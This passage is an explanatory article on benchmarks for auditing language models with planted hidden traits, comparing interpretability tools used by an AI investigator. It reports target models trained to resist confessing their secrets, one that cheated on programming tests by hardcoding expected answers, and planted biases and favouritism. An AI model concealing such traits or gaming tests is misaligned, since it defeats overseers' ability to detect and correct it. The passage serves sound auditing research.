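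On average, the five internal tools helped only with models that had trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The team had used six of those 14 models to tune its tools, which may have inflated the result. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Activation oracles and the confession vector did best, each beating ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

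### Good evidence, badly used

These scores measure a tool together with the investigator using it. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that gave the expected answers to the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output format of programming contests, which was an excellent clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

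Tools could also distract the investigator. Investigators that had read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could give the target plain text to continue, it never did. This is why adding a helper made such a difference. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as investigators improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is already well behind the strongest models, so a better investigator might get much more from the same autoencoder.

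Internal evidence did sometimes help. The investigator noticed one document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either of two helpers that needed no internal access. The autoencoder helped because features about regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But no internal tool helped it discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracles all read activations from 50 general questions, and a trait that depends on who is asking may leave little trace in those activations.

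AuditBench therefore gives good evidence about which tools help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. But psychologists studying the popcorn story already have rival explanations to choose between, so InterpBench is a closer comparison for a question as specific as theirs. The methods that did well on InterpBench all need access to the network's internals.

AuditBench also doesn't compare these tools with searching the training data. The comparison would be unfair for many of its models, because anyone with the 40,000 training documents could just read a description of the secret.

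### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

The planted traits in all these studies may differ from traits that emerge in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. By comparing activations from before and after fine-tuning, an AI investigator could infer the subject much more accurately than by questioning the model. If a trait developed gradually over trillions of words, there might be no such concentrated change, and no earlier copy of the model without the trait to compare it with.

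The way researchers plant a trait can also favour a particular tool. Having the target continue plain text, with a helper, worked in over 80 per cent of investigations of the models trained on documents. These models had learned their secret from plain text, so they tended to reproduce it in this setting. Similarly, the investigator discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff when it had the target write the user's messages. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. Both tools partly recovered the training data, and they might do much worse on a trait with a less clear-cut origin in training.

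Planted traits may be harder to find than ordinary ones in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, and a model that picked up a bad habit by accident usually wouldn't have had that training. So the success rates for planted traits could be either higher or lower than those for ordinary traits.

The benchmark's results are a better reason to doubt that success carries over. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The base model and the 14 behaviours were the same as before, and only the training had changed. If the tool that works best on one kind of planted secret doesn't help with another, we have little reason to expect it to work on a secret nobody planted.

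A different problem, Lindsay argues, is that knowing the answer can mislead the researcher. Someone who knows that a chip has a clock will look for one, find it, and credit the method. People also tend to plant things they can easily describe, such as a short program or a preference for Russia, so a method that can find only simple, familiar things will do well in tests. She is more impressed when a method reveals a mechanism that nobody expected and new experiments then confirm it. The small transformer that turned out to add by rotation is a good example. Barez and colleagues cite several recent papers that likewise call for claims about networks to be reproducible and open to disproof.

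### What a better test would look like

The main thing to vary is how the trait gets into the model. To study flattery, for example, researchers could fine-tune one set of models on examples of it, as in AuditBench. In a second set, they could scatter the same examples throughout post-training. In a third, they could include no examples and reward replies that users like, so that flattery develops as a side effect, as it probably does in commercial models. They would keep the data and checkpoints for all three. If the same methods did best in every set, we could have some confidence in using them on a model with an unknown history. If their ranking changed as the training became more natural, we would know not to trust results from the first set.

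The test should also include models with no planted trait. AuditBench gives the investigator ten guesses and counts one correct guess as a success. An investigator that always guessed flattery as one of the ten would succeed on every model with that planted trait, without looking at any evidence. Including models without a planted trait would let researchers measure false alarms, as Lindsey did in the concept-injection experiments. Adding traits would also be more useful than repeating investigations, because 16 attempts on the same model reveal little about how a method would perform on a fifteenth trait.

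Researchers could run a version of this on the popcorn story without waiting for larger models. Using the training method from InterpBench, they could make one small transformer that answers by keeping track of what the woman has seen and another that repeats the label. They would choose stories on which both give the same answers, then ask people who hadn't built either network to use the method being tested to work out which was which. A method that failed would be a poor choice for studying a commercial model, and one that passed would still need to be tested on a model that learned from ordinary text, where even the builders don't know the answer. The best available check on such a model is to use the method to predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried, and then try it.
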